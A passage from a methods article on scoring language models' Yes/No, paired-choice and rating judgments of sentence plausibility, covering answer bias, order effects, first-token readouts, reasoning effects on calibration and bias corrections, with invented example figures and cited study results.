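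The paired criterion ignores whether each answer is Yes or No and asks only whether the margin is larger for the good sentence. Pasternak writes it as a sum:

log P(Yes | good) + log P(No | bad) > log P(Yes | bad) + log P(No | good)

Rearranging the terms gives margin(good) > margin(bad). Ide and colleagues choose the sentence with the higher rescaled probability of Yes, which always gives the same result.

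The rules can give very different scores for the same output. Here are invented margins for four pairs:

| Good sentence | Margin | Bad sentence | Margin | Single answers right | Both right | Paired criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The archer released the arrow | 0.69 | The archer released the interview | 0.22 | 1 of 2 | no | yes |
| The teacher bought the laptop | 1.20 | The laptop bought the teacher | −0.80 | 2 of 2 | yes | yes |
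| The actor won the award | −0.30 | The actor won the battle | −1.50 | 1 of 2 | no | yes |
| The nanny tutored the boy | 0.40 | The boy tutored the nanny | 0.90 | 1 of 2 | no | no |
| Score | | | | 62.5% | 25% | 75% |

Chance is 50% for single answers, 25% for getting both right and 50% for the paired criterion. Suppose a model answers Yes with probability p regardless of the sentence. It is right about the good sentence with probability p and about the bad one with probability 1 − p, so its average accuracy on single answers is always 50%. It gets both right with probability p(1 − p), which is 25% when p is one half and lower otherwise, reaching 0 for a model that always gives the same answer.

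The paired criterion is the closest match to log-probability scoring, which also depends only on which sentence of a pair scores higher. The single-sentence rule is harder to meet because the margin has to be above zero for one sentence and below zero for the other. When Hu and Levy tested grammar judgments on single sentences, they scored string probabilities by comparing pairs but scored Yes/No answers one sentence at a time. Chance was 50% for both, but the Yes/No answers had to meet the harder rule. Part of the advantage they found for string probability may therefore come from a general lean towards Yes or No in the models' answers. The single-sentence rule is still the right one for a researcher who wants to know whether the model would tell a user that a sentence is implausible.

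### Reading a rating

Given a rating prompt, the model assigns a probability to each number on the scale. The researcher can take the most probable number, as in ordinary text output, or the probability-weighted mean of all the numbers. Suppose the model's rating probabilities for the archer sentences are as follows (also invented).

| Rating | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | Most probable | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
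| Arrow | 0 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 6 | 6.10 |
| Interview | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 6 | 5.25 |

The most probable rating is 6 for both sentences, but the means rank them correctly. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared the most probable rating with the mean when models rated replies to users' requests from 1 to 9. When Llama 3.1 8B rated two replies separately, the most probable ratings were tied in 35% of pairs. The mean was higher for the better reply in 69% of those ties. Using the mean raised Llama's overall accuracy from 72.2% to 79.3%, and GPT-4o's from 84.0% to 88.0%. On a 99-point scale, the most probable ratings still tied in 24% of pairs for Llama and 20% for GPT-4o.

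Katz (2026), in *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains*, plots the surprisal of every point on scales from 1 to 5 and 1 to 9. The lowest point on the curve is the model's preferred rating. Katz measures uncertainty with entropy, the average surprisal over the scale:

entropy = −Σ P(k) × log P(k), summed over the ratings k

In the example, entropy is 1.16 for the arrow and 1.46 for the interview, because the interview's ratings are more spread out. In Katz's tasks, which included detecting figurative language and statements about causes, entropy tended to be higher for ambiguous items. Neither study tested plausibility ratings, but the arithmetic is the same. Ending the scale at 7 or 9 also avoids confusing "10" with "1", since "10" may begin with the token "1".

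### Running a paired choice in both orders

Models often favour one label or position, so the result from a single order reflects both that bias and the model's preference between the sentences. Suppose the arrow sentence comes first and the model gives answer 1 a probability of 0.8 and answer 2 a probability of 0.1. The margin for the arrow sentence is log(0.8/0.1) = 2.08. If the sentences are swapped, the model might give answer 1 a probability of 0.6 and answer 2 a probability of 0.3. The arrow sentence is now answer 2, so its margin is log(0.3/0.6) = −0.69.

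The model answers 1 both times. A researcher who ran only the first order would count the item as right, and one who ran only the second would count it as wrong. Song and colleagues average the two margins. If p₁ is the prompt with sentence s₁ first and p₂ the prompt with s₁ second, the preference for s₁ is

½ × {[log P(1 | p₁) − log P(2 | p₁)] + [log P(2 | p₂) − log P(1 | p₂)]}

For the archer pair this average is ½ × (2.08 − 0.69) = 0.69, a moderate preference for the arrow. Averaging cancels the bias because the bias raises the margin in one order and lowers it in the other. If d is the preference for the arrow sentence and b the bias towards answer 1, the margins are d + b and d − b, and their average is d. Here b is 1.39, twice d. The bias cancels exactly only if it is equally strong in both orders, which may not be true of real models.

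Pasternak's rule for paired choice uses the same sum without the factor of one half, so it gives the same winner. Chance accuracy is 50%. If only the model's text output is available, the researcher can require the right answer in both orders, which lowers chance accuracy to 25%, or count a disagreement between the orders as a tie.

Randomising the order across items is a weaker remedy. It stops a model that always answers 1 from scoring 100% on a test that always puts the good sentence first. But the bias still determines the model's answer on individual items such as this one, and those errors move the score closer to chance.

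### When the first token is not the answer

Reading the first token of a reply works only if the reply starts with the answer. An instruction-tuned model may start with "Sure" instead, and the label probabilities at that position are then weak evidence of the answer that follows.

*My Answer is C* compared the answer label with the highest first-token probability to the option chosen in the written reply, using six instruction-tuned models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families. On 414 opinion questions, the two differed 66.2% of the time for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and 13.3% of the time for the 70-billion-parameter version. Refusals caused many, but not all, of the mismatches. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, the smaller model's mismatch rate was 51.4%. Its accuracy was 41.0% when scored by written answer and 34.9% when scored by first token.

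Adding an example of the answer format could make the results worse by biasing them toward the example's answer. When the prompt contained a sample question with the answer C, the first-token method gave C about 85% of the time for the largest Llama 2 model, compared with 32% when the prompt had an instruction to start with a single letter and no example.

*Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by much the same team, also found that when the mismatch rate was high, typos and reordered options changed written answers less often than they changed first-token answers. For Mistral 7B, with a mismatch rate of only 10.2%, the two methods were about equally stable. Gemma 7B usually began its reply with "Answer:", so the researchers tried reading a later token. This helped slightly, but the written answers remained more stable.

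These models are old, and their mismatch rates don't apply to current ones. Mismatches come from how a model begins its replies, which can change with any new model or prompt. Researchers can easily check for them by having the model write full replies to a sample of the items and counting how often those replies agree with the first-token answer.

The usual remedy is to supply the opening of the answer. Song and colleagues added "My answer is" after each question for this reason, and Pasternak used the same words in some prompts. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues, 2025) tested a longer opening that ends in "my answer is:" with eight instruction-tuned models on 14 multiple-choice tests. Average accuracy rose for every model, by between 1.8 and 25.9 percentage points. Gemma 2 9B gained the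 most, and its MMLU score rose from 33.9% to 72.1%. Accuracy did not rise on every test, however. The older Gemma 7B fell from 77.5% to 64.3% on a test of moral decisions.

A supplied opening also helps prevent a less obvious error, in which the first token matches a label but means something else. Cappelletti and colleagues give the example "A possible answer could be C", which a first-token reading would count as A. Numbering the options avoids this confusion.

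The remedy works only with an interface that lets the researcher write the start of the reply, and it prevents the model from opening with a refusal or an objection to the question. If many of the model's free replies are "it depends", the margin between Yes and No doesn't show this.

### Reasoning before the answer

When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, by default or on request, the margin between the answer-token probabilities reflects that reasoning as well as the question and the sentence. The reasoning usually points to one answer.

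Suppose the model reasons that an archer might also be a journalist, so the interview sentence is plausible. The probabilities of Yes and No may then be 0.99 and 0.01, a margin of 4.60. In another run, the model might conclude that archers release only arrows, and the margin could be −4.60. Both margins are far from the 0.22 that the direct question gave, and neither shows how close the decision was.

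*Multiple Choice Questions* (Fu, Conde and colleagues, 2025) compared seven models' direct answers on MMLU with their answers after step-by-step reasoning. Reasoning raised the probability of the chosen option for every model, and raised it more for wrong answers than for right ones. It also increased every model's calibration error (the average gap between the probability a model gives its answers and the share of them that are right) on questions where the model gave the same answer both ways. The error rose from 0.06 to 0.21 for Llama 3.1 8B, but only from 0.07 to 0.09 for GPT-4o.

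*The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026) reports a similar effect in models that answer questions about images. It calls the effect implicit answer conditioning, because the reasoning commits the model to an answer before the answer token appears. After reasoning, the answer-token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones less well, even where accuracy improved. The decline was larger in a version of one model that its developer trained to reason than in the ordinary version prompted to reason step by step. Confidence was lower on average when the reasoning was longer, so length alone doesn't explain the overconfidence.

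Asking for a short explanation before the score can also narrow a model's ratings. In experiments by Wang, Zhang and Choi, it reduced the standard deviation of GPT-4o's scores from 0.103 to 0.039 on a scale from 0 to 1. Mean scores were more accurate without the explanation in 30 of 40 comparisons. But omitting it could greatly reduce accuracy when a small model had to choose directly between two replies. On one test, the accuracy of Prometheus 2 7B fell from 75.4% to 33.4%.

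There is a way to get a graded measure from a model that reasons. The probability of Yes over all the reasoning r that the model might write is

P(Yes | question) = Σ P(r | question) × P(Yes | question, r)

Reading the answer token's probability after one piece of reasoning gives only the last factor, for that r. To estimate the whole sum, the researcher can run the prompt many times and count the share of Yes answers. If the interview sentence gets 7 Yes answers out of 10 and the arrow sentence gets 10, the shares rank the pair correctly. Welch and colleagues found that agreement across ten sampled answers remained a reliable guide to correctness after reasoning, and often became a better one. The method takes more computation and gives only rough estimates from a few runs, but it works when an interface returns no probabilities.

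### Nine methods on the same sentence pairs

Ide and colleagues (NAACL 2025) compared nine ways of getting a judgment from a model. They used 67,000 English and 16,000 Chinese minimal pairs, and six models in each language. The pairs test grammar rather than plausibility.

Three of the nine methods score the plain sentence, using its string probability or one of two length-adjusted versions. Three more apply the same scores to a sentence inside a template that introduces it as grammatically acceptable. A seventh uses a template that contains both sentences and labels one acceptable and the other not. The last two are an A/B prompt, read as restricted text, and a Yes/No prompt, scored by the paired criterion. The table gives the percentage accuracy of four of the nine methods, averaged over five wordings of each template or prompt.

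| Language and model | Plain sentence | Sentence in template | A/B prompt | Yes/No prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, Llama 3 base | 79.6 | 84.4 | 77.4 | 73.6 |
| English, Llama 3 instruction-tuned | 77.1 | 83.5 | 81.9 | 88.9 |
| English, Mixtral base | 82.5 | 84.0 | 76.5 | 84.1 |
| English, Mixtral instruction-tuned | 82.3 | 83.5 | 80.5 | 84.0 |
| English, Qwen2 base | 80.4 | 83.9 | 80.8 | 89.0 |
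| English, Qwen2 instruction-tuned | 79.7 | 80.1 | 82.5 | 86.8 |
| Chinese, Llama 3 base | 83.2 | 85.7 | 68.0 | 76.3 |
| Chinese, Llama 3 instruction-tuned | 80.4 | 82.9 | 69.2 | 76.9 |
| Chinese, Yi 1.5 base | 86.8 | 87.4 | 74.2 | 78.2 |
| Chinese, Yi 1.5 instruction-tuned | 85.3 | 86.8 | 75.5 | 81.7 |
| Chinese, Qwen2 base | 85.4 | 87.9 | 77.3 | 87.2 |
| Chinese, Qwen2 instruction-tuned | 85.4 | 86.2 | 80.9 | 83.9 |

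The Yes/No prompt worked best for five of the six models in English, and putting the sentence in a template worked best for all six in Chinese. The template is the safer choice because it beat the plain sentence every time, while the Yes/No prompt did worse than the plain sentence for the base version of Llama 3 in English and for five of the six models in Chinese.

The template method is a hybrid of log-probability scoring and asking. As in log-probability scoring, the researcher adds up the log-probabilities of tokens, and the model doesn't have to answer anything. Ide and colleagues summed over the whole text, including the template. When the template's words come before the sentence, they add the same amount to both totals and cancel. They still affect the probabilities of the sentence's own tokens, though. The template mentions acceptability, so the score depends partly on what the model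 has learned about that word. Bayes' rule separates the two parts. If T is the template text, then

log P(s₁ | T) − log P(s₂ | T) = [log P(s₁) − log P(s₂)] + [log P(T | s₁) − log P(T | s₂)]

Here P(s) is the probability of the sentence averaged over everything that might come before it. This is close to ordinary string probability, so the first bracket is roughly the comparison without the template. The second bracket measures how much better the statement "this is acceptable" fits one sentence than the other, which is close to what a Yes/No question measures. If the template didn't change the probabilities the model gives the sentences, the second bracket would be zero.

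The A/B prompt's poor results are harder to interpret. Ide and colleagues showed each pair in one random order and kept only the text of the answer, while the Yes/No prompt benefited from margins. Some models also strongly favoured one letter; Mixtral's base version answered A in 70% of the English pairs. In a study of which word in a sentence should carry emphasis, Pasternak read both prompt types from probabilities and ran paired choices in both orders. Paired choice generally did better than Yes/No, especially in larger models. But the readout probably doesn't fully explain the poor A/B results, because Ide and colleagues' two-sentence template also did badly, and it doesn't require the model to choose a letter.

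The two best methods made different mistakes. Yes/No prompts were better at subject–verb agreement for most models, while templates were better at sentences with omitted words and at quantifiers such as "fewer than six". Yes/No prompts were also less affected by length differences between the two sentences. Combining the methods by majority vote helped. With three votes from Yes/No prompts and two from templates, the base version of Qwen2 reached 90.2% in English, compared with 88.6% for the majority vote of 20 people.

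To adapt the template to plausibility, a researcher could write "The following sentence describes a plausible event" and score each archer sentence after it. Ide and colleagues didn't test this, and one of their results suggests that role swaps could be difficult. On English pairs whose two sentences contain the same words in a different order, the two best methods averaged 71.6% accuracy across models, against 87.9% on other pairs. People's accuracy fell much less, from 89.7% to 83.1%. Both sentences of a role swap are grammatical, so the result may not carry over, but a plausibility study should report role swaps separately.

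## When the model gives the same answer to every item

A model asked a Yes/No question about each sentence in a test may answer Yes every time, even for absurd sentences. These identical answers provide no information about how the sentences differ, but the difference between the log-probabilities of Yes and No for each sentence still may.

### A constant bias and a part that varies

We can split the answer margin for a sentence s into two parts:

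margin(s) = b + x(s)

The bias b is the same for every sentence, while x(s) varies by sentence. A forced answer depends only on the sign of b + x(s). If x(s) is never far enough in the opposite direction to cancel b, every answer is Yes when b is positive and No when b is negative.

The two pairs in this example come from Kauf and colleagues' materials, but the ratings and probabilities are invented. The probabilities of Yes and No sum to 1 here, so the margin is the log-odds of Yes.

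| Sentence | Human rating | P(Yes) | Answer | Margin | Margin minus the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The teacher bought the laptop | 6.5 | 0.98 | Yes | 3.89 | 1.29 |
| The nanny tutored the boy | 5 | 0.95 | Yes | 2.94 | 0.34 |
| The boy tutored the nanny | 3 | 0.90 | Yes | 2.20 | −0.41 |
| The laptop bought the teacher | 1.5 | 0.80 | Yes | 1.39 | −1.22 |

The first two sentences are plausible and the last two are not. All four answers are Yes, so their variance is zero and their accuracy is 50%. But the margins rank the sentences exactly as people do. The mean margin is 2.60, which is the estimate of b, and x(s) is never below −1.22, so no margin is close to zero.

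The high mean margin counts as a bias here because half the sentences are implausible. If all four had been plausible, four Yes answers would have been correct.

Real biases can be close to constant. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-3 a few labelled examples and asked it to label another text as positive or negative. They found that the model's biases typically produced a simple shift in its output probabilities. With one prompt, GPT-3 gave almost every text a high probability of Positive, so it labelled many negative texts as positive. Raising the cut-off for Positive from 0.5 to 0.68, which corresponds to a bias of 0.75 in the margin, would have made it 94% accurate.

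### What the scores look like

The usual scoring rules treat a constant answerer very differently.

| Scoring rule | Score of a model that always answers Yes |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on single sentences | The share of plausible sentences: 50% in the example, 80% if four in five are plausible |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% |
| Both sentences of a pair right | 0% |
| F1 score for Yes | 67% in the example |
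| Paired criterion, using margins | Anything from 0% to 100%; 100% in the example |
| Correlation with human ratings | Undefined |

The F1 score combines the share of Yes answers that are right (here 50%) with the share of plausible sentences that get a Yes (100%), so it rewards a model for always answering Yes. A balanced accuracy of 50% can come from a model that always gives the same answer or from one that guesses at random. A both-right score well below the 25% expected from guessing suggests a strong lean toward one answer. For example, the base version of Mistral got 14% on role swaps in Kauf and colleagues' tests.

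The correlation is undefined because its formula divides by the spread of both variables:

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(hᵢ − h̄) / √[Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(hᵢ − h̄)²]

Here aᵢ is the answer to sentence i (1 for Yes, 0 for No), hᵢ is its average human rating, and ā and h̄ are the means. If every answer is Yes, each aᵢ − ā is zero and the formula gives 0/0. Statistics software usually returns a missing value. If the researcher averages the correlations of several models and leaves out the missing ones, the average covers only the models whose answers varied. Replacing the missing value with zero is also wrong, because it reports that the answers and ratings are unrelated when the correlation could not be calculated.

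How a regression fails depends on which variable it predicts. Suppose the researcher predicts ratings from answers, with rating = α + β × answer. If the answer is always 1 and the mean rating is 4, the data determine only that α + β = 4, so a slope of 0 fits as well as a slope of 4. If the researcher instead predicts answers from ratings, ordinary linear regression gives a slope of exactly zero with no error, which looks like a precise finding that the model's answers don't depend on plausibility. In a logistic regression, which predicts the log-odds of Yes, the best intercept is infinite, so the software stops at an arbitrary large number or issues a warning.

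Nearly constant answers are more likely to mislead because the software gives no warning. If the model answers No only to "The laptop bought the teacher", the correlation with the ratings is 0.76. Moving that single No to "The teacher bought the laptop" changes the correlation to −0.76. In a larger test, the correlation still depends on the few items with the rarer answer.

### Published cases

Kauf and colleagues found this problem when testing plausibility in context. In their experiment with the girl dressed as a canary, they also asked models, with a Yes/No prompt, whether each target sentence made sense. For some items, a model gave the same answer in the control, anomalous and critical conditions. Most of the base models often favoured one answer, though Kauf and colleagues don't give a count. The instruction-tuned models followed the human pattern better but accepted implausible sentences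 too often when no context was given.

Because of these constant answers, the researchers compared models with people by distance rather than correlation. On their similarity score, log-probabilities of the target word scored 0.40 to 0.51. Yes/No answers scored between −0.05 and 0.06 for the base models and between 0.13 and 0.30 for the instruction-tuned models. The researchers describe the score as running from 0 to 1, so the negative value suggests that they calculated it differently.

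A distance can always be computed, but it can make constant answers look informative. In the four-sentence example, the ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1 are 1, 0.7, 0.3 and 0. Four Yes answers, coded as 1, have a similarity of 0.37 to these ratings by the published formula, even though they don't distinguish between the sentences.

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked six base models and their post-trained versions (trained further to act as assistants) whether German texts were written by a person or an AI. The study used three collections of texts, and in 23 of the 36 combinations of model and collection, the model gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts.

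In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) tested 29 models on Yes/No questions about simple inferences, such as whether someone who will probably attend a party might attend it. They switched off step-by-step reasoning where possible. Qwen3 0.6B, a very small model, was right on 94% of the questions whose correct answer was Yes and 9.5% of those whose correct answer was No. Its overall accuracy was 54.8%, which looks slightly better than guessing.

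Hasan and colleagues therefore score each model by the lower of those two accuracies, which they call the competence floor. A model that always gives the same answer scores 0, and a fair coin scores 0.5. Only 9 of the 29 models scored above 0.5, and the best, Gemma 4 31B, reached 0.675. The researchers conclude that most of the models answer from a fixed bias rather than from the logic. The floor shows that the answers are lopsided, but not that the models fail to distinguish the questions, because it is calculated only from the answers. The model in the four-sentence example would also score 0.

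In *RBCorr*, Bhatt and Ivanova (2026) tested 12 models on several sets of questions, including short reading-comprehension items such as "Julie travelled to the park. Is Julie in the bedroom?" The base version of Llama 3.1 8B gave the same answer to about 91% of these items, although Yes and No were correct equally often. Its rare answers were still very informative, because practically all of them were correct. Its accuracy was 59.0%, the highest possible with such a split, since the common answer can be right for at most 50% of the items and the rare answer for at most 9%.

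Researchers have found similar biases in grammaticality studies, including the tendency to answer Yes that Dentella, Günther and Leivada reported in 2023. These figures show that the problem affects many models and more than one kind of question, but they don't estimate how often constant answers occur in plausibility tests.

### The same answer on every run

Variance across items, meaning how much the model's answers differ from sentence to sentence, is different from variance across repeated runs of the same prompt. A model can give the same answer to a given sentence on every run and still answer Yes to some sentences and No to others.

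Repeated answers depend on decoding, the rule for choosing a token from the next-token distribution. Many experiments use a temperature of 0, which always selects the most probable token. At higher temperatures the program picks tokens at random, and if only Yes and No are allowed,

P(Yes at temperature T) = 1 / (1 + e^(−margin/T))

For "The laptop bought the teacher", with a margin of 1.39, the model answers No in 20% of runs at a temperature of 1, in 6% at 0.5 and never at 0. The model's probabilities are the same in all three cases, so identical answers at temperature 0 don't show that it is certain. Twenty of these identical answers contain the same information as one, so treating them as independent answers from 20 participants greatly understates the statistical error.

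Repeated sampling can still recover the differences between sentences, but it is slow. In the example, the expected shares of No at a temperature of 1 are 2%, 5%, 10% and 20%, and the difference between 2% and 5% reaches twice its standard error only after about 300 runs per sentence. Reading the margins takes much less computation if the interface provides them.

A model's answers can also be stable under one prompt and vary under another. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) reports that when models were asked what probability words such as "possible" express, several recent ones, including GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, showed near-zero variance across trials on nearly every word. When the prompt also asked for an explanation, their answers for "possible" varied sharply. The paper suggests that explaining the answer brought out several interpretations of the word, while the short prompt had produced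 one default. For "very unlikely", however, asking for an explanation reduced the variance in every model whose answers had varied much without one.

If 20 participants all call a sentence plausible, 20 people with different experience have reached the same judgment, whereas 20 runs of one model show only how concentrated its output distribution is. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) sampled 200 replies to each of a set of survey vignettes and found that instruction-tuned models' replies varied less than people's. Base models' replies varied more than those of instruction-tuned models, but many more of them were invalid. *Large Language Models for Psycholinguistic Plausibility Pretesting* (Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant, 2024) found the same narrow spread in plausibility ratings from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Researchers therefore shouldn't read P(Yes) = 0.8 as a prediction that 80%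 of people would say Yes.

### Checking the answers

The first check is to count the Yes and No answers separately for plausible and implausible sentences, and for each version of the prompt. Pooling the versions can hide the problem. In Laubrock's study, the base version of OLMo 2 7B answered "AI" for 89% of short chat messages when the prompt named the options in one order and for 0% in the other. The pooled rate is about 45%, which looks balanced.

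Reversing the question can also reveal a contradiction, as when a model answers Yes to both "Is this event plausible?" and "Is this event implausible?" The reversed question should use "implausible" rather than "not plausible", since Hasan and colleagues' models were right on 52.3% of questions with words such as "incorrect" but only 33.6% of the matching questions with "not correct".

If the interface returns probabilities, the researcher should then look at the mean and spread of the margins and calculate the AUC, or area under the curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen plausible sentence has a higher margin than a randomly chosen implausible one, with ties counting as half:

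AUC = (number of comparisons won + ½ × number tied) / (number of plausible sentences × number of implausible sentences)

In the example, both plausible sentences have higher margins than both implausible ones, so the AUC is 4/4 = 1. Adding a constant to every margin doesn't change any comparison, so b doesn't affect the AUC. A value of 0.5 means the margins don't separate the two groups, and a value below 0.5 means the implausible sentences tend to have higher margins. Four sentences are far too few for a real test, since random margins would give an AUC of 1 with probability 1/6.

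Psychologists make the same separation with signal detection theory. Sensitivity, written d′, measures how well a judge distinguishes two kinds of item, and the criterion, c, measures the lean toward one answer. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), a study of when models decide to act, gives the standard formulas:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of plausible sentences that get a Yes, and F is the share of implausible sentences that do. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so 0.5 becomes 0. If H is 0.95 and F is 0.80, d′ is 0.80 and c is −1.24, which indicates some sensitivity and a strong bias toward Yes. If the model answers Yes to every sentence, H and F are both 1 and z is infinite, so neither d′ nor c can be calculated. Laubrock avoids this problem by calculating sensitivity from the margins, as d′ = √2 × z(AUC).

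### Recovering the differences

The simplest fix is to subtract the mean margin from each margin. In the example, this changes the last two answers to No and raises accuracy from 50% to 100%. The method assumes that the bias is constant and that about half the sentences are plausible. If the test didn't include the sentence about the laptop buying the teacher, the mean of the other three margins would be 3.01, and "The nanny tutored the boy", at 2.94, would wrongly become a No.

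Bhatt and Ivanova reduce this risk by estimating the correction from a separate calibration set with equal numbers of Yes and No items. They subtract each answer's mean log-probability in that set from its log-probability on each test item. About 100 calibration items were generally enough for stable results. These items need known correct answers and should not be part of the final test.

Zhao and colleagues' method needs no labelled items. They replace the test text with something that has no content, such as "N/A", and treat the model's answer to it as the bias. With one of their prompts, GPT-3 gave "N/A" a 61.8% probability of being positive, although an unbiased model should give 50%. They divide each answer's probability by its probability for the content-free text and choose the larger result. For two answers this amounts to subtracting one margin from another:

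corrected margin(s) = margin(s) − margin(content-free text)

The method improved accuracy by up to 30 percentage points, but the gain depends on the choice of content-free text. In one sentiment test, accuracy was 66.5% without correction, 69.1% using "the", 74.2% using "N/A" and 79.4% using "the man". Zhao and colleagues averaged over three such texts, which makes the result less dependent on any one choice.

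A content-free text may still favour one answer. *Batch Calibration* (2023) gives an example from a task in which the model judges whether one text follows from another. If both texts are "N/A", they match, so the model has good reason to say that one follows from the other. *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (2023) replaces "N/A" with random words from the test set. Neither choice is clearly neutral for plausibility. "N/A" doesn't describe an event, and a random string such as "boy the released award" doesn't describe a sensible one, so a model could reasonably answer No to both. If P(Yes) for the content-free text were 0.93 in our example, subtracting its margin of 2.59 would correct all the answers. If P(Yes) were 0.30, the correction would add 0.85 to every margin and worsen the lean toward Yes.

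Bhatt and Ivanova compared three corrections. These are the percentage accuracies for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. The "batch mean" correction is estimated from the test items without using their correct answers.

| Questions | Uncorrected | Content-free text | Batch mean | Balanced calibration set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension (bAbI) | 59.0 | 70.8 | 85.5 | 87.9 |
| Properties of things (COMPS) | 79.0 | 85.9 | 87.5 | 87.0 |
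| Everyday situations (EWoK) | 65.9 | 72.5 | 71.9 | 72.5 |
| Social science exam, four options (MMLU) | 69.7 | 55.7 | 69.7 | 69.4 |

COMPS and EWoK come closest to measuring plausibility, with questions such as "Does a trolley bask in the sun?" All three corrections raised accuracy on these two sets by 6 to 9 points, but correcting with the content-free text greatly lowered accuracy on the exam. The instruction-tuned version was less biased, and correcting with the balanced set improved its accuracy by at most 2.1 points on the three Yes/No sets.

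A correction also has to be estimated again for each experiment. Bhatt and Ivanova counted a correction as successfully transferred if it kept at least 80% of the improvement in both bias and accuracy. Only 10% of transfers between models or between prompts met this standard, and 22% of transfers between datasets did.

With minimal pairs, the paired criterion from the previous section does not require estimating b, because subtracting one margin from the other cancels the bias. This works even if the bias varies from pair to pair, as long as it is equal for the two sentences within each pair. For example, if a model is more biased toward Yes on short sentences, re-centring the whole set does not remove that extra bias, but comparing two sentences of equal length does. However, the paired criterion shows only which sentence of a pair is more plausible.

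If only the model's text output is available, the researcher can switch to a paired-choice prompt, which doesn't offer accepting both sentences as an option. The researcher still has to run each pair in both orders, because the labels and positions of the sentences can bias the answer. The model may also not choose either sentence. In *Grammaticality Representation in ChatGPT as Compared to Linguists and Laypeople* (2024), ChatGPT sometimes replied that both sentences were equally grammatical.

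### When the margins are flat too

None of these repairs helps if x(s) is unrelated to plausibility. Suppose P(Yes) is 0.90 and 0.91 for the two plausible sentences, and the same for the two implausible ones. The margins are 2.20 and 2.31 in each group, and the AUC is 0.5. Re-centring still produces two Yes and two No answers, but only half of them are right. Subtracting the mean makes some margins negative whenever the margins differ, so varied answers after re-centring are not evidence that the repair worked.

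Margins can be informative even when their spread is small. If the plausible sentences had consistently received 0.91 and the implausible ones 0.90, the AUC would be 1. However, Laubrock found that running the same model on two types of graphics processor changed an item's margin by up to 0.10, almost the entire difference between 2.20 and 2.31. The researcher should therefore repeat the calculation on the same hardware for all items and put a confidence interval around the AUC, for example by resampling whole sentence pairs. If the interval is wide and includes 0.5, the test can't settle whether the margins separate plausible from implausible sentences. If it is narrow and close to 0.5, they separate them poorly or not at all.

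In Laubrock's 36 combinations, the margins' sensitivity (d′) ranged from −1.01 to 1.64, with many values near zero. The lowest value corresponds to an AUC of about 0.24, so a human-written text usually had a higher margin for "AI" than an AI-written one. Re-centring can't correct this reversed ranking, but flipping the answers would help on that collection. The flip might fail elsewhere, because Laubrock also found that features typical of AI writing in one collection could be typical of human writing in another.

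Flat or reversed margins still don't prove that the model lacks the information. Laubrock trained simple classifiers on the models' internal states, and they separated the two kinds of text well in every collection. Another prompt or measure may succeed where the Yes/No question fails. When Pasternak marked the emphasised word in a sentence with random symbols, Yes/No prompts stayed near chance even when scored with the paired criterion, which removes a constant bias. On the same sentences, string probability was above chance for all 17 models, and paired choice was well above chance for the larger ones.

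## How the answer format changes the result

The bias b in the answer margin can come from a model's preference for the word Yes, the label A, the option printed first, or agreement with whatever the question proposes. The usual Yes/No prompt combines three of these preferences, because Yes is also the first option and the answer that agrees with the question. To find out which one matters, a researcher keeps the sentence fixed and changes one feature of the prompt at a time. The remedy depends on the cause. For example, reversing the order of the options cancels a preference for the first one but doesn't affect a tendency to agree.

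### The words Yes and No

A researcher can test whether the answer words affect the result by asking the same question with different ones. For example, "Is this event plausible? Answer Yes or No" becomes "Is this event plausible or implausible? Answer Plausible or Implausible". If the words Yes and No have no effect, the model should call the same share of sentences plausible with both prompts.

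Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, made this comparison to look for acquiescence, the tendency of people in surveys to agree with a statement whatever it says. Braun tested five instruction-tuned models on nine legal text classification tasks, seven in English, one in German and one in Polish. For a contract clause, the neutral question offers the answers "Valid" and "Void", and the Yes/No version asks whether the clause is valid. A third version asks whether the model agrees that the clause is valid, and a fourth asks whether it disagrees. These percentages for the 3,394 English questions come from Braun's counts.

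| Model | Second option, neutral question | No, Yes/No question | No, "agree" question | No, "disagree" question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.1 | 41.0 | 32.9 | 41.0 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 20.3 | 61.5 | 58.3 | 21.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 12.1 | 29.3 | 24.7 | 47.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47.9 | 62.8 | 62.0 | 7.9 |
| GPT-4o | 37.3 | 63.2 | 58.2 | 43.5 |

The Yes/No format moved all five models toward No in English. The number of answers equivalent to No rose by between 31% (Llama 3.3) and 203% (Mistral). As a share of all answers, those increases were 15 and 41 percentage points. There was no clear pattern in German, where the changes ranged from −24% to 220%, or in Polish, where they ranged from −29% to 536%. The 536% is so large partly because Gemma chose the second option for only 144 of the 3,453 neutral Polish questions.

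The last two columns of the table don't support Braun's conclusion that in English the models favour the word No, whether it expresses agreement or disagreement. A consistent model answers No to exactly one of the "agree" and "disagree" questions, so its two percentages of No answers should add up to 100. For four of the models they add up to between 70 and 80, so these models answered Yes to both questions more often than No to both. GPT-4o's total is 102.

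The shift between formats is therefore clear, but a preference for the word No may not be the cause. The neutral questions always listed the option equivalent to Yes first, so a stronger preference for the first option in that format could explain part of the shift. Braun also used only legal texts and only one wording for each version.

### The polarity of the question

Changing the question from "Is this event plausible?" to "Is this event implausible?" reverses the correct answer, so a model biased toward answering Yes will tend to give contradictory answers.

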